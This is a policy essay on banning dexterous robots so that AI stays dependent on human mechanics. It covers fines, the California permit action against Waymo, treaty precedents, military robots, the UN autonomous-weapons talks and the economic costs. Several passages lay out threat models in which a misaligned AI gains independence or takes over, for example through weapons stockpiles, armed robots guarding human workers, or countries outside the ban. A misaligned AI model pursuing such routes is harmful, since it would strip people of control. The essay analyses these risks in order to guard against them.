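To make using the robot unprofitable on average, the fine must exceed the break-even amount, which depends heavily on how often inspectors detect violations. The break-even fine is $6 million at a 1% chance of detection, $600,000 at 10% and $120,000 at 50%. Confiscating a $20,000 robot adds $2,000 a year to the expected cost at a 10% chance. The dockers' penalty of $10,000 a day would reach $600,000 after 60 days, but it applies to a terminal that breaks the rules, regardless of how many machines are involved.

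A company with 100 such robots would face a fine of $60 million, which might be more than it owned. Once a fine exceeds what a company owns, raising it further adds no deterrence, and the regulator has to improve detection instead. Paying informants might help. A tenth of a $600,000 fine would give a technician $60,000 for reporting one robot, as much as the robot saved in a year.

The break-even fine would be lower where wages are lower. The Mercator Institute cites a Chinese brokerage that assumes labour costs of 80,000 yuan a year. If a robot saved all of that and the chance of detection were the same, the break-even fine would be 800,000 yuan, or roughly $118,000.

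These calculations assume the owner wants money. A fine would not deter a misaligned AI, or a group trying to seize power with its help, because neither would expect to pay it. An enforcement agency would need the power to find and disable their robots. Fines could still help by keeping the number of robots in ordinary businesses low.

### California's order against Waymo

A recent case shows how quickly a regulator can act when it controls a permit. On 5 November 2026, three driverless Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame, California. The next day, another tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that on 11 November, six days after the first incident, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles changed Waymo's permit to keep its driverless cars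 off freeways.

Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides everywhere it offered them, including in Arizona, Texas and Florida, where the department has no authority. The pause affected five of the company's 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026) in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. The restriction will last until Waymo shows it has fixed the problem, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. The department had taken a similar approach before. It revoked the permit of another company, Pony.ai, after a test car hit a road divider and a traffic sign in October 2021, according to a California State Assembly document.

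The department had several advantages. Waymo's cars drive on public roads, where police and passers-by can film them, and one company runs the whole fleet and wants to keep its permit for city streets. California's 2026 rules also let emergency officials order a fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. Regulators of dexterous robots would have some of these advantages if the robots needed permits and their makers ran them as a fleet. But a channel that can stop every robot at once would be valuable to a hijacker, so it would need strong protection.

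The comparison with self-driving cars is weaker for robots working indoors. A car that drives into a construction zone alarms people, but nobody has a reason to complain about a robot that replaces servers without trouble. Enforcement was imperfect even on the roads, as Waymo's cars entered construction zones again after the company had faced restrictions following similar incidents in May. Waymo also has an incentive to cooperate, because it can return to freeways by making its cars safer. A company whose robot is illegal because it is too skilful has no such incentive, unless it is willing to make the robot less skilful.

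### When countries have held back a technology

People tend to underestimate how often international restraint has worked, partly because machines that were never built are easily forgotten. Most of the 30-odd countries that started or considered nuclear weapons programmes gave them up. Building a bomb takes years and brings in no revenue in the meantime, and inspectors can track the uranium and plutonium it requires. Governments also abandoned atomic aircraft, radioactive "death dust" and Edward Teller's plans for a ten-gigaton bomb. Robots are different because companies can sell them at every stage of development, starting with clumsy ones.

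A closer precedent is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out CFCs, the gases that were destroying the ozone layer. Like dexterous robots, CFCs had many civilian uses and a few large producers. But the main producers could sell substitutes, and scientists could detect violations by measuring gases in the air. Emissions of one banned gas rose after 2012, and researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, where the authorities then cracked down. Illegal robots leave no such trace, so the nearest equivalent to air measurements would be accounts of the gears and magnets used to build them.

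Past restrictions have failed for several reasons. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty against biological weapons but secretly ran a huge weapons programme. It could hide the programme because the treaty had no inspections and a weapons laboratory looks much like a medical one. The naval treaty of 1922 halted most battleship building for over a decade, but the signatories put their money into cruisers just under the treaty's 10,000-ton limit, and Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave. Robot makers could similarly build machines just below a legal limit on dexterity. The bans on gig mills and ribbon looms were weakened by disputes over their wording, the profits from evading them and competition from places without a ban.

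| Feature | Effect in earlier cases | Dexterous robots |
|---|---|---|
| A few large producers | Helped to phase out CFCs | Share it for now |
| Evidence visible from a distance | Helped with CFCs and battleships; missing for biological weapons | Factories share it, but robots indoors do not |
| Good substitutes | Helped with CFCs | Share it partly, since people can do the work but often at higher cost |
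| Profit at every stage | Undermined bans on looms and gig mills; missing for nuclear weapons | Share it |
| A definition that is easy to sidestep | Weakened the naval treaty and the gig-mill Act | Share it |
| Widespread moral revulsion | Helped against nuclear and biological weapons | Mostly lack it |

An agreement would be easiest to verify if it began with production limits and factory inspections while only a few factories made robots, as with CFCs. Once thousands of owners depended on robots, restricting them would be more like restricting ribbon looms. Even an imperfect law might slow investment in the early period. English investors long neglected mechanised sawmills because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. Discouraging investors would do little to stop armies, which can order robots without expecting a profit.

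## Military robots and countries outside the ban

An army that wanted dexterous robots could ignore a ban, and its rivals might then feel obliged to build their own. The commenter on Understanding AI who proposed the ban expected this objection. "Rogue nations" might develop dexterous robots for war, the commenter wrote, but other countries could destroy them with big, clunky robots, which would still be legal. These would be "strong and good at blowing stuff up" but unable to fully maintain themselves or other robots. This reply works only if clumsy robots can win a war while still needing human mechanics.

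### Fighting without hands

A weapon does not need hands to find and kill people. The Harpy drone, for example, circles over an area until it detects an enemy radar, so nobody has to know beforehand where the radar is. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026) explains that the Harpy compares the radar's signal with a stored library and dives on the radar if they match.

The war in Ukraine offers the best recent evidence on ground robots. *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (Farrell, 2026) reports that Ukraine's ground robots carried out 7,511 missions in January 2026 and more than 30,000 in October. These totals include supply runs and evacuations, so they don't show how often the robots fight. *„Ukraiński Terminator”. Pierwsze roboty humanoidalne przechodzą testy* (Rzeczpospolita, 2026) gives 66,000 missions for the first half of the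 year, an average of 11,000 a month, so the October figure was almost three times that average.

Russia also uses ground robots and loses many of them. Ukraine says it hit more than 4,000 in 2026, forcing Russia to send soldiers and armoured vehicles on supply runs instead (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*). The Ukrainian General Staff has counted only 3,213 since 2022. Both figures come from one side in the war, and they can't be counts of the same thing. The larger one may include robots that were damaged but not destroyed.

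In one attack, Ukraine sent 28 armed ground robots and no soldiers at Russian lines. Russian drones stopped the robots, but Axe (2026), in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, expects the defeat to matter little because Ukraine is building tens of thousands of ground robots. An army that fights with cheap machines accepts heavy losses and sends more machines.

Humanoids have barely begun military trials. In 2026 the American start-up Foundation Future Industries gave Ukraine two of its Phantom MK-1 robots to test in reconnaissance and non-combat supply work. InternetUA's *Випробування в Україні допомогли вдосконалити робота Phantom MK2* (2026) reports that the MK-1 had short battery life, poor protection from water and dust, and too little strength for heavy loads. The trials also showed that a robot in the field needs tougher joints and needs to be able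 to get up after a fall. The company says the MK-1's successor, the MK2, can carry 91 kilograms, and plans to start making it in early 2027.

Euronews' *When will humanoid robots go to war?* (2026) reports the company's forecast that humanoids may become weapons by 2027. The company has an interest in making this forecast, and it ran short of cash in October and paid its staff late. Its present defence work is in logistics, but it does not rule out armed versions for the American military, provided a person makes the final decision to use force. Amir (2026), in *Ukraine wants combat humanoid robots*, expects much simpler wheeled machines to keep their advantage for now because they are cheaper to make in large numbers.

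The commenter is therefore probably right that clumsy robots could beat dexterous ones on a battlefield, at least for the next few years. But a country with dexterous robots would have little reason to send them into battle. It could keep them in depots and factories to build and repair the same crude drones that everyone else uses.

### Keeping a robot army working

An army needs hands mainly behind the front line:

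| Task | Need for dexterous hands | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and attacking a target | None | Sensors, software and explosives are enough |
| Driving supplies to the front | None | The robot only has to carry its load |
| Loading, rearming and refuelling | Some | Simple machines could manage with standard pallets and connectors |
| Repairing battle damage | High | The damage is different each time |
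| Building new robots | Some | Factory arms do the repeated steps, but people do the awkward ones and fix the arms |

People almost certainly still repair the robots in Ukraine. As of early 2026, no one had demonstrated a robot that could wire the inside of a desktop computer on a laboratory bench, an easier job than fixing a vehicle that has hit a mine. The number of mechanics behind each robot matters more to the dependence argument than the number of missions, but it can't be worked out from a mission count.

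A simple formula shows what robot mechanics would be worth to an army:

Share of robots working = hours between faults ÷ (hours between faults + hours out of action)

Suppose a ground robot runs for 100 hours between faults and is then out of action for 50 hours because mechanics are scarce. Two-thirds of the robots will be working at any time. If robot mechanics that can work around the clock cut the 50 hours to 10, the share rises to 91%. An army of 10,000 robots would then have about 9,100 working machines instead of 6,700. An army with human mechanics could match it by owning about 3,600 more robots. On these assumptions, dexterous robots give a real advantage in repair, but a richer opponent could offset it by buying more robots. The advantage in manufacturing could be much larger, because it would grow as robots built more factories.

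The commenter also replied that clumsy robots would need people to maintain them. This is true of ground vehicles but matters less for disposable weapons, since nobody repairs a drone that blows itself up. People have to build such drones, and perhaps store and launch them, but an army can build them years in advance. An AI that gained control of a large stockpile could fight until the stockpile ran out, even if every factory worker had gone on strike.

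Armed robots could also keep the people who maintain them under guard. Coefficient Giving argues that an autonomous army able to maintain itself would face far fewer obstacles than an AI that has to work through people. An army of clumsy robots would still depend on human mechanics, who could refuse to work, but refusing is dangerous when the robots are armed. The commenter's reply therefore offers good protection against an AI that wants to do without people, but not much against one that is content to rule them. Coefficient Giving lists the technical requirements for a "robot army" as an open question, and asks whether dexterity, self-repair, long-duration autonomy or swarm coordination matters most for safety.

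### Countries that stay out

China's absence from the ban would matter most, because Chinese companies make most of the world's humanoids. Other countries could not simply destroy China's robots, since China has nuclear weapons. Even against a weaker country, the best time to attack would be before its factories had produced many robots, so military enforcement could mean starting a war over machines that had not yet hurt anyone.

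A country outside the ban could also make the ban much less useful to everyone else. If dexterous robots maintained the data centres and power stations in one large country, a misaligned AI there would no longer need that country's technicians. It could then threaten people elsewhere, even in countries that still relied on human mechanics. The commenter therefore wanted a rule that could be enforced worldwide.

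A country outside the ban could replace its own workers with robots, but its AI would still need chips, chipmaking machines and materials from other countries. Members of the ban could delay the AI's independence by refusing to supply these, much as the United States restricts exports of advanced chips. Until it had rebuilt the missing industries, the AI would depend on foreign workers and its stockpiles. This protection is weakest against China, which has been trying for years to make its own versions of the parts it imports.

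The labour argument for the ban is less vulnerable to foreign military robots. Unlike robots in foreign factories, robots that repair a foreign army's equipment do not take jobs from people at home.

### Where the UN talks stand

Governments have been discussing limits on lethal autonomous weapons, which critics call killer robots, for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty with 128 member countries. On 21 November 2026, a conference in Geneva ended without agreement to negotiate a binding treaty. An expert group will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an "instrument", and governments will decide later whether it should be binding, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

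The convention works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed treaty negotiations, and campaigners counted 98 countries that supported a binding agreement or were open to one. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing humanitarian law covers the technology. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that at about 2 a.m. the draft text still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30 a.m., "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

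The UN's disarmament chief was more positive, calling the result a "significant achievement", though she acknowledged that Secretary-General António Guterres had hoped for a binding deal in 2026, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). In September, nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining these weapons, Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports.

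GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the expert group's working draft, defines a lethal autonomous weapon system by what it does. A system counts if it combines weapons with technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. The group dropped "identify" in May 2025 and restored it that December, according to the Lieber Institute article. A United Nations transcript records Nigeria's delegate praising the definition as functional and "technologically neutral".

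A treaty with this definition would do almost nothing to keep AI dependent on people. It would cover the Harpy, which has no hands, but not a humanoid robot that repairs Harpys, because the repair robot is not a weapon. It also would not cover an armed humanoid if a person chose its targets. Supporters of a ban on dexterous robots would need a separate agreement on hardware.

Such an agreement might be easier to inspect than a ban on autonomous weapons. An inspector can at least see and count a robot's hands, while a drone that picks its own targets can look exactly like one whose operator picks them. Armies would also have to give up less. American policy does not prohibit building or using lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), and the major powers are already developing them. Dexterous military robots hardly exist, so governments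 might give them up more readily, especially if they could keep their drones.

Restricting dexterous robots is also harder politically than banning autonomous weapons. Many people feel that a machine should not decide to kill someone, and campaigners against autonomous weapons can appeal to that feeling, but few people object to a machine changing a wheel. Armies short of people also have a practical reason to want robot mechanics. Rzeczpospolita describes a dramatic shortage of people at the Ukrainian front.

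Løvold thinks countries serious about regulating AI weapons will have to work outside the convention. Supporters of the 1997 treaty against landmines did this, and well over 100 countries joined, but the United States, Russia and China stayed out. The landmine treaty still reduced the use of mines in many places. A treaty on dexterous robots would achieve much less with partial membership, because most of the robots could come from a country that had not signed.

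### Banning the act or the technology

Rodney Brooks, the roboticist who doubts that humanoids will soon become dexterous, argued earlier against rules aimed at a technology in *AI/ML Is Not Uniquely Powerful Enough To Need Controlling*. He points out that engineers built precise cruise missiles and landed people on the Moon without anything we would now call AI, and could build swarms of killer drones without it too. In his view, banning AI in weapons would be futile because weapons makers would reach the same result by other means. Brooks says people who dislike what weapons do should "work to ban the things they do". He also challenges anyone who wants to control AI research to name one person who would have to behave differently and explain how that would make the world safer.

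The convention's members have already applied the principle once, in 1995, when they banned laser weapons designed to blind people permanently but let armies keep using lasers to measure distances and guide bombs.

A ban on dexterous robots passes Brooks's test of specifying a change in behaviour, since it identifies which machines manufacturers must stop making. His point about substitutes is harder to answer, because the ban would not stop an army from redesigning its vehicles so that clumsy machines could swap whole wheels and engines, just as companies could redesign a data centre.

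But the dependence argument concerns what robots are able to do, and there may be no harmful act to ban. A million robots replacing failed servers would make people less safe even if they all obeyed the law, because they would remove a reason for an AI to keep people alive. A law against using robots to seize power would come too late, because by the time an AI broke it there might be nobody able to enforce it. Brooks's principle suits weapons better, since a government can punish an army that uses them, and the threat of punishment may deter others.

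His argument helps in choosing between rules. A rule that only people may do repairs at data centres and power stations comes closer to banning what robots do, though it doesn't cover dexterous robots that an army keeps elsewhere.

### Three ways to treat armies

A government could ban dexterous robots for civilians and exempt its armed forces. Vermeer and colleagues at RAND accept a similar exemption in their proposed civilian ban on armed robots run by AGI, which would hold "even if they are allowed for military use cases". That suits their paper, which is about hijacked robots and leaves out warfare between states. Most of the labour argument for a ban would also still hold with a military exemption, because armies employ a small share of manual workers.

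A military exemption would largely defeat the aim of keeping AI dependent on human maintenance. The army would pay companies to solve the problems that make robots clumsy, and would keep their factories open. A later government could then license the working designs to everyone. People would also have less warning before robots became numerous. At Davidson and Hadshar's rate of roughly one doubling a year, a military fleet of 100,000 would grow to 16 million in about seven years, compared with about 14 years for 1,000 research robots. The military fleet would also belong to the organisation with the most weapons, and would often be kept at bases with their own power supplies.

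The exemption would probably also spread to companies that supply the armed forces. Chipmakers and power companies could ask for their plants to count as military sites, and Intel's waiver from the FCC suggests that a government might agree. The Department of War already decides on exemptions for foreign robots, but it would be a poor judge of who else should have dexterous robots if it wanted them for itself.

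Including armies in the ban would best preserve AI's dependence on human maintenance, because no factory could lawfully build dexterous robots for anyone. Armies would lose little fighting power at first, since they could keep drones, armed vehicles and bomb-disposal robots with simple grippers. But military bases are harder to inspect than ordinary workplaces, and each government would worry that its rivals were cheating. Governments might accept that risk if dexterous robots only shortened repair times, as in the example above, because they could offset a cheating rival's advantage with more machines. Few would accept it if the robots could multiply a country's weapons output, so the ban is most acceptable while the robots still perform poorly.

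A cap would let each army own a limited number of dexterous robots, perhaps for work in contaminated areas or on damaged submarines. The limit would have to account for the total across all armies. If ten countries had 10,000 robots each, the world would have 100,000, as in the military exemption example. If they had 1,000 each, the world would have 10,000, and reaching 16 million would take about three more doublings than it would from 100,000.

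A cap on the number of robots has the same weakness as an exemption for research, because a few robots are enough to develop the design and its software. The law could then control only how fast factories copy the robots.

A cap on military robots should limit production capacity as well as the number of robots an army owns. If an army may own 1,000 robots and each lasts four years, it needs only 250 new ones a year. Inspectors who found a production line able to make 50,000 would have good reason to suspect that the government was preparing to leave the agreement, even if the army owned exactly 1,000.

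## What a ban would cost

People would have lost almost nothing from a ban on dexterous robots in 2026, because hardly any existed. Later, they would go without cheaper goods, help caring for the elderly, relief from dangerous work and perhaps faster growth. Any estimate of these losses therefore depends on a forecast of how good the robots would have become.

### Cheaper goods and services

Market projections are a poor guide to this loss. *A Comprehensive Review of Generative Physical Artificial Intelligence* (2026) repeats forecasts of 1.3 billion AI-powered robots by 2035 and a market worth $178 billion by 2033. If companies sold those robots evenly over ten years, a market of that size would come to about $1,400 per robot. Most would have to be simple machines such as vacuum cleaners, which a ban on dexterous robots would not cover.

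Reports from car factories are more cautious. In *Les robots humanoïdes dans les usines automobiles*, Loupia (2026) cites economists and roboticists who doubt the efficiency gains that makers promise from humanoids at BMW, Hyundai and Tesla. People are still faster than the robots, according to *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* (Carscoops, 2026). In *China’s humanoid robots aren’t smart enough to take your job* (2026), industry executives say the machines struggle when a task departs from its programmed routine.

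For a sense of scale, suppose that dexterous robots eventually work as fast as people. Each runs for 4,000 hours a year at a cost of $8 an hour and replaces labour that costs $25 an hour. If American output is about $32 trillion a year, then:

- each hour of robot work saves $25 − $8 = $17
- a million robots save 1,000,000 × 4,000 × $17 = $68 billion a year, about 0.2% of output
- fifty million robots save $3.4 trillion a year, about a tenth of output

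The figure of $8 an hour is plausible but not certain. *Models Matter* (2026), a paper on how robots learn tasks that involve contact, puts a complete one-arm system at about $60,000, and its energy figures imply a working life of about 20,000 hours. The equipment then costs $3 an hour and the electricity 4 cents, which leaves about $5 for repairs, software and supervision. A humanoid with delicate fingers might cost more and wear out sooner.

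The figure for fifty million robots is less reliable. They would work as many hours as 100 million full-time employees, more than half the American workforce. Wages and prices would change long before there were that many robots, and many of the robots would be doing extra work worth less than $25 an hour. The saving also becomes extra output only if the people the robots replace find other useful work.

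Faults would reduce the saving quickly. Suppose that for every hour a robot is out of order, its owner loses $25 of work and pays a person $25 to fix it. The saving per hour is then $17 minus $50 times the share of hours lost:

| Hours lost to faults | Saving per robot hour | A million robots | Fifty million robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $17 | $68 billion | $3.4 trillion |
| 10% | $12 | $48 billion | $2.4 trillion |
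| 20% | $7 | $28 billion | $1.4 trillion |
| 34% | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

Slowness has a similar effect. The arm in *Models Matter* works around the clock to do about 75% of what a person does in an eight-hour shift, so it runs at a quarter of human speed. If it cost $8 an hour to run, it would lose money even if it never broke down, because it would do only $6.25 worth of work an hour. According to the paper, a two-arm version should reach between half and two-thirds of human speed, which would make its work worth $12.50 to $17 an hour. A ban that costs nothing at first could therefore become expensive after fairly modest improvements to the robots.

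### Care for old people

Japan's health ministry estimated in 2024 that the country would need 2.72 million care workers in 2040, about 570,000 more than it had in 2022. Higher pay or more immigration would narrow the gap, but taxpayers or families would have to fund the raises, and other ageing countries want the same migrants. Robots that took over a fifth of care workers' tasks would do the work of about 544,000 people, nearly enough to close the gap.

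The best evidence on robots in care comes from a 2017 survey of about 860 Japanese nursing homes. Homes that buy robots may differ from those that don't, so the researchers compared places where subsidies made robots cheaper with places where they didn't. Shorenstein APARC's *Robots Ease Elder Care Shortages Without Displacing Workers or Diminishing Care Quality* reports that adopting robots was associated with 28% more care workers and 39% more nurses. All the growth was in flexible, often part-time jobs. The homes also had less trouble keeping staff. These results depend on the subsidies affecting staffing only through robots, but a prefecture that paid for robots might also have helped its nursing homes in other ways. Eggleston, Lee and colleagues (2026) conclude that robots "may not be detrimental" to workers or the quality of care.

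Nursing home residents seem to have gained in some ways and lost in others from robots. *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes* (Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston, 2024) links robots to less use of restraints and fewer pressure ulcers. In a later brief, Lee and colleagues report that robots meant to help residents move about were associated with more falls.

However, the robots in these homes were mostly lifting aids, walking and bathing aids, bed sensors and companion robots. None of them needs dexterous hands, so a ban would leave their benefits in place. It would rule out machines that could wash, dress and feed someone. Nobody yet knows how well such machines would work or how many frail people would accept them.

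### Dangerous work

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 5,283 deaths from injuries at work in 2023. Transport incidents caused 1,942 of them, and better vehicles would prevent more of those than robot hands would. If dexterous robots could prevent a quarter of the other 3,341 deaths, the benefit would be about $11 billion a year, based on the US transport department's value of about $13 million for each death prevented. That estimate excludes nonfatal injuries and illness.

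A ban would leave roofers, loggers and farm workers doing dangerous work that dexterous robots might otherwise do. These workers die at thousands of ordinary workplaces, and an exemption that covered all of those would allow robots almost everywhere. A narrower exemption could allow a few thousand dexterous robots for damaged reactors and burning buildings, and so few robots would do little to make AI self-sufficient. Some dangerous jobs don't need a new kind of robot. Binder (2026) points out in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that people have used remote manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s.

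### The industrial explosion

Davidson and Hadshar describe a much larger possible loss in their research note. They argue that AI and robots could start an "industrial explosion", in which robots and factories build more of themselves. The argument has five steps:

1. A shortage of workers limits industry today. A company can build a second factory but cannot manufacture the staff for it.
2. AI takes over design and management, and helps human workers produce more by guiding them.
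3. Robots replace those workers, so industry can make everything it needs, including its own labour.
4. Owners invest much of the output in more mines, power stations, factories and robots, which then produce still more.
5. Experience and new technology make each doubling faster than the last.

Davidson and Hadshar estimate the speed by imagining that the world used all its machines and buildings to extract materials and make more machines and buildings, then asking how long the existing stock would take to reproduce itself. They estimate that the first doublings would take about a year each.

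Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving, gets a similar answer from American government statistics. Binder calculates how fast an economy could grow if robots did all the work, using the 2017 input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and companion tables of the equipment each one holds. Americans now consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most investment replaces worn-out equipment because extra factories would have no staff. If robots could staff those factories, owners could invest far more in expansion.

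*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* gives a more detailed version of the calculation, and *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* allows companies to change their production methods:

| Assumption | Time for output to double |
|---|---|
| 2017 methods, with all output reinvested | About a year |
| People consume half of output | 20 months |
| Robots and computing cost ten times as much, and factories keep their present hours | Just over two years |
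| No fossil fuels, at today's costs | Closer to two years than one |
| Methods adapted to robots | Four to eight months |

Every row assumes that AI and robots can do all the work. Binder's $30,000 robot pays for itself in six weeks by working 1,000 hours without a break, at $30 an hour. On the same basis, the $60,000 arm in *Models Matter*, working at a quarter of human speed, would take about 48 weeks to pay for itself, and it can do only a few kinds of work.

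Growth would also start more slowly than the table suggests, because there are almost no robot factories yet. Binder expects total production to take several years to double and robot output to rise from near zero to tens of millions in a few years. Electricity generation would take four years to double and another two to double again. Prices of physical goods would rise at first because investors would compete for machinery and builders. During those few years, a ban might keep everyday goods cheaper.

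Energy is the tightest bottleneck with current technology, according to *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4*. Cheap oil would run out once the economy had grown severalfold, though electricity could replace much of it. One reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* thought chip production would be hard to expand because it is complex and takes a long time to build. The reply was that chips are a small part of the equipment needed, though the analysis had not looked at them in detail.

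Another reader asked who would buy so much, since nobody needs a new car every other day. One answer was that rival countries could put unlimited output into an arms race, which most people would be glad to avoid. Binder pointed to a more serious loss, because giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output.

### Why the gains could be modest

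Many economists expect AI to have much smaller effects than AI optimists do. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes the disagreement largely to bottlenecks, or "weak links", which limit output however much everything else improves. For example, an economy with unlimited software would still need people to lay bricks.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, express this as a formula. If machines become infinitely good at tasks that make up a share *s* of the economy, output is multiplied by:

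(1 ÷ (1 − *s*)) ^ (σ ÷ (1 − σ))

Here σ measures how easily one task can substitute for another. The paper sets it at 0.3, which means not easily, and assumes that thinking work makes up a third of the economy. The formula then gives 1.5 to the power 0.43, or about 1.19 (the paper gives 1.18), so even infinitely productive AI would raise output by less than a fifth.

The same formula implies that a ban would cost more once AI had taken over thinking work. Suppose physical work makes up another third of the economy. Automating both kinds of work would multiply output by 3 to the power 0.43, or about 1.60. If AI had already taken over thinking work, keeping all physical work for people would cost the difference between 1.60 and 1.19, or 41% of today's output. If people still did the thinking work, the cost would be 19%. Both figures overstate the cost of banning only dexterous robots, since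 specialised robots would still be allowed.

Their simulations show that growth depends heavily on whether the last few tasks are automated. If automation continues at its historical pace, incomes in 2060 are 13% above their previous trend. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040 and then explodes before 2060, unless people must always do some essential tasks, as a permanent ban would legally require.

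The formula holds output in the other tasks fixed, so office workers who lose their jobs to AI add nothing elsewhere. Binder disagrees, arguing that if people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before it needed more people. Under a ban, though, people would keep far more than one task in 20. If physical tasks were half of all work, moving everyone into them would only double output.

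Other research suggests a ban might matter little for a long time. In an illustrative calculation in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025), machines take over thinking work after about 11.5 years and physical work after about 92. A ban would then do little economic harm for most of the 80 years in between, but this result depends on assumed costs, and robots already fold laundry commercially. In *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, Kording and Marinescu (2025) argue that AI can expand much faster than physical capital and labour. As Penn Today explains, extra intelligence then adds less and less if physical inputs stay the same. That is a reason to expect little growth from AI alone, but it also makes robots that could expand those physical inputs more valuable.

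A ban would leave many of AI's other benefits in place. Summarizing related work by Jones, *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (Conversable Economist, 2026) suggests that better health from AI-based research might matter more than economic growth. A robot ban would still allow such research, but people would have to do the delicate laboratory work.

### Why the cost rises with time

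Even if each of the 16,000 or so humanoids made in 2025 had saved its owner $68,000 a year, as in the example, doing without them would have cost only $1.1 billion a year. Suppose that, without a ban, a country would have a million dexterous robots in some later year, and that the number would double every year after that. At the same saving per robot, a ban would cost the country $68 billion in the first year and $1.1 trillion in the fifth, which is more than half of the five-year total of $2.1 trillion.

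An early ban would still bring these later losses, but it would avoid the extra cost of removing machines that people already rely on. Scrapping fifty million robots at $30,000 each would destroy $1.5 trillion of equipment, and employers would have to train people for jobs that nobody had done for years. Vermeer and colleagues at RAND likewise argue that designs and standards are fairly cheap to change while the industry is young. An early ban would also meet less resistance, since few people miss a service they have never had, but that lack of experience would make it harder for voters to judge what they are giving up.

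A country with a ban would also fall further behind every year if other countries allowed the robots. Binder notes that in an economy that doubles annually, a two-year head start means four times the production.

### Whether a cheaper option exists

Vermeer and colleagues found few if any broad limits that would avoid economic loss, and they think the benefits of robots outweigh the risks in most settings. But they also expect that if the security risks grow, policymakers who act early will probably not regret it.

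A ban on dexterous hands would cost less if companies could easily use clumsier robots instead. Binder thinks they often could, because capable AI can do a lot with simple grippers, and factories can mount tools directly on robot arms. But those robots could also do maintenance, so the same substitutes that lower the ban's cost would make it less effective at keeping AI dependent on people.

The critic on Understanding AI who thought alignment would be cheaper than Lee's plan wanted to avoid the loss altogether, and compared the plan to avoiding cars because driving is risky. But the critic admitted that alignment might fail and said people should consider Lee's plan in that case. Trying alignment first makes sense if people can tell in time that it has failed. If they find out only after millions of robots are in use, switching to Lee's plan will be very expensive, and a misaligned AI may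 already control some of the robots.

The commenter who proposed the ban thought its benefits might justify even a huge cost. As a rough calculation, if preventing one death is worth $13 million, saving all 340 million Americans would be worth about $4,400 trillion. A ban that cost $3.4 trillion a year would then be worthwhile if it reduced the yearly chance of everyone in the country dying by about 1 in 1,300. At $68 billion a year, a reduction of 1 in 65,000 would be enough.

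These thresholds are low, and they would be lower if the calculation counted future generations and other countries. But nobody has shown that a ban would reduce the risk by even that much. It would leave several routes to an AI takeover open, and it would do less if large countries didn't join. Governments might reduce the risk more by spending the same money and effort on alignment research or on protecting data centres. They could do both, so this comparison matters most if a ban would take support away from that work.

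### A temporary ban

A ban that lasted five or ten years could avoid the most expensive period and give researchers time to work on alignment. But robots might arrive all at once when the ban ended, because engineers would have kept improving control software in simulation and on legal machines, and AI would have advanced too. One reader of Inference Magazine argued that sufficiently capable AI could pilot existing robots directly, as human operators do, without years of robotics research.

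The robots would arrive more suddenly if the law had let companies build humanoids with simple hands. Factories starting from the 2025 output of 16,000 humanoids and doubling it every year would need six years to reach a million a year. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that AI might shorten this by designing the robots and managing the people who built them. But if companies already owned five million humanoids with simple hands, they could make many of them dexterous within months by installing new software or better hands.

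Ending the ban suddenly would hurt workers too. Suppose that without a ban robots would have displaced five million people over ten years, or 500,000 a year. If companies caught up within two years of a ten-year ban ending, they would displace 2.5 million a year. Robots would also enter homes and hospitals before their makers knew much about how they fail there, unless the law had allowed trials.

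A fixed end date would let investors build factories in advance and start production as soon as the ban ended. The law could instead end the ban when independent testers were satisfied that AI systems were aligned. That would tie the ban to its purpose, but there is no agreed test of alignment, and people who wanted to keep the ban to protect jobs could always ask for more evidence.

Ending the ban gradually would be safer than ending it all at once. A regulator could license 100,000 dexterous robots in the first year and double the number of new licences each year, for a total of 3.1 million after five years. It could stop issuing licences if robots began to replace too many maintenance workers or if testers found a misaligned system. This would work only if the ban had also limited stocks of humanoid bodies and spare hands. Otherwise, companies could convert machines they already owned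 into dexterous robots.
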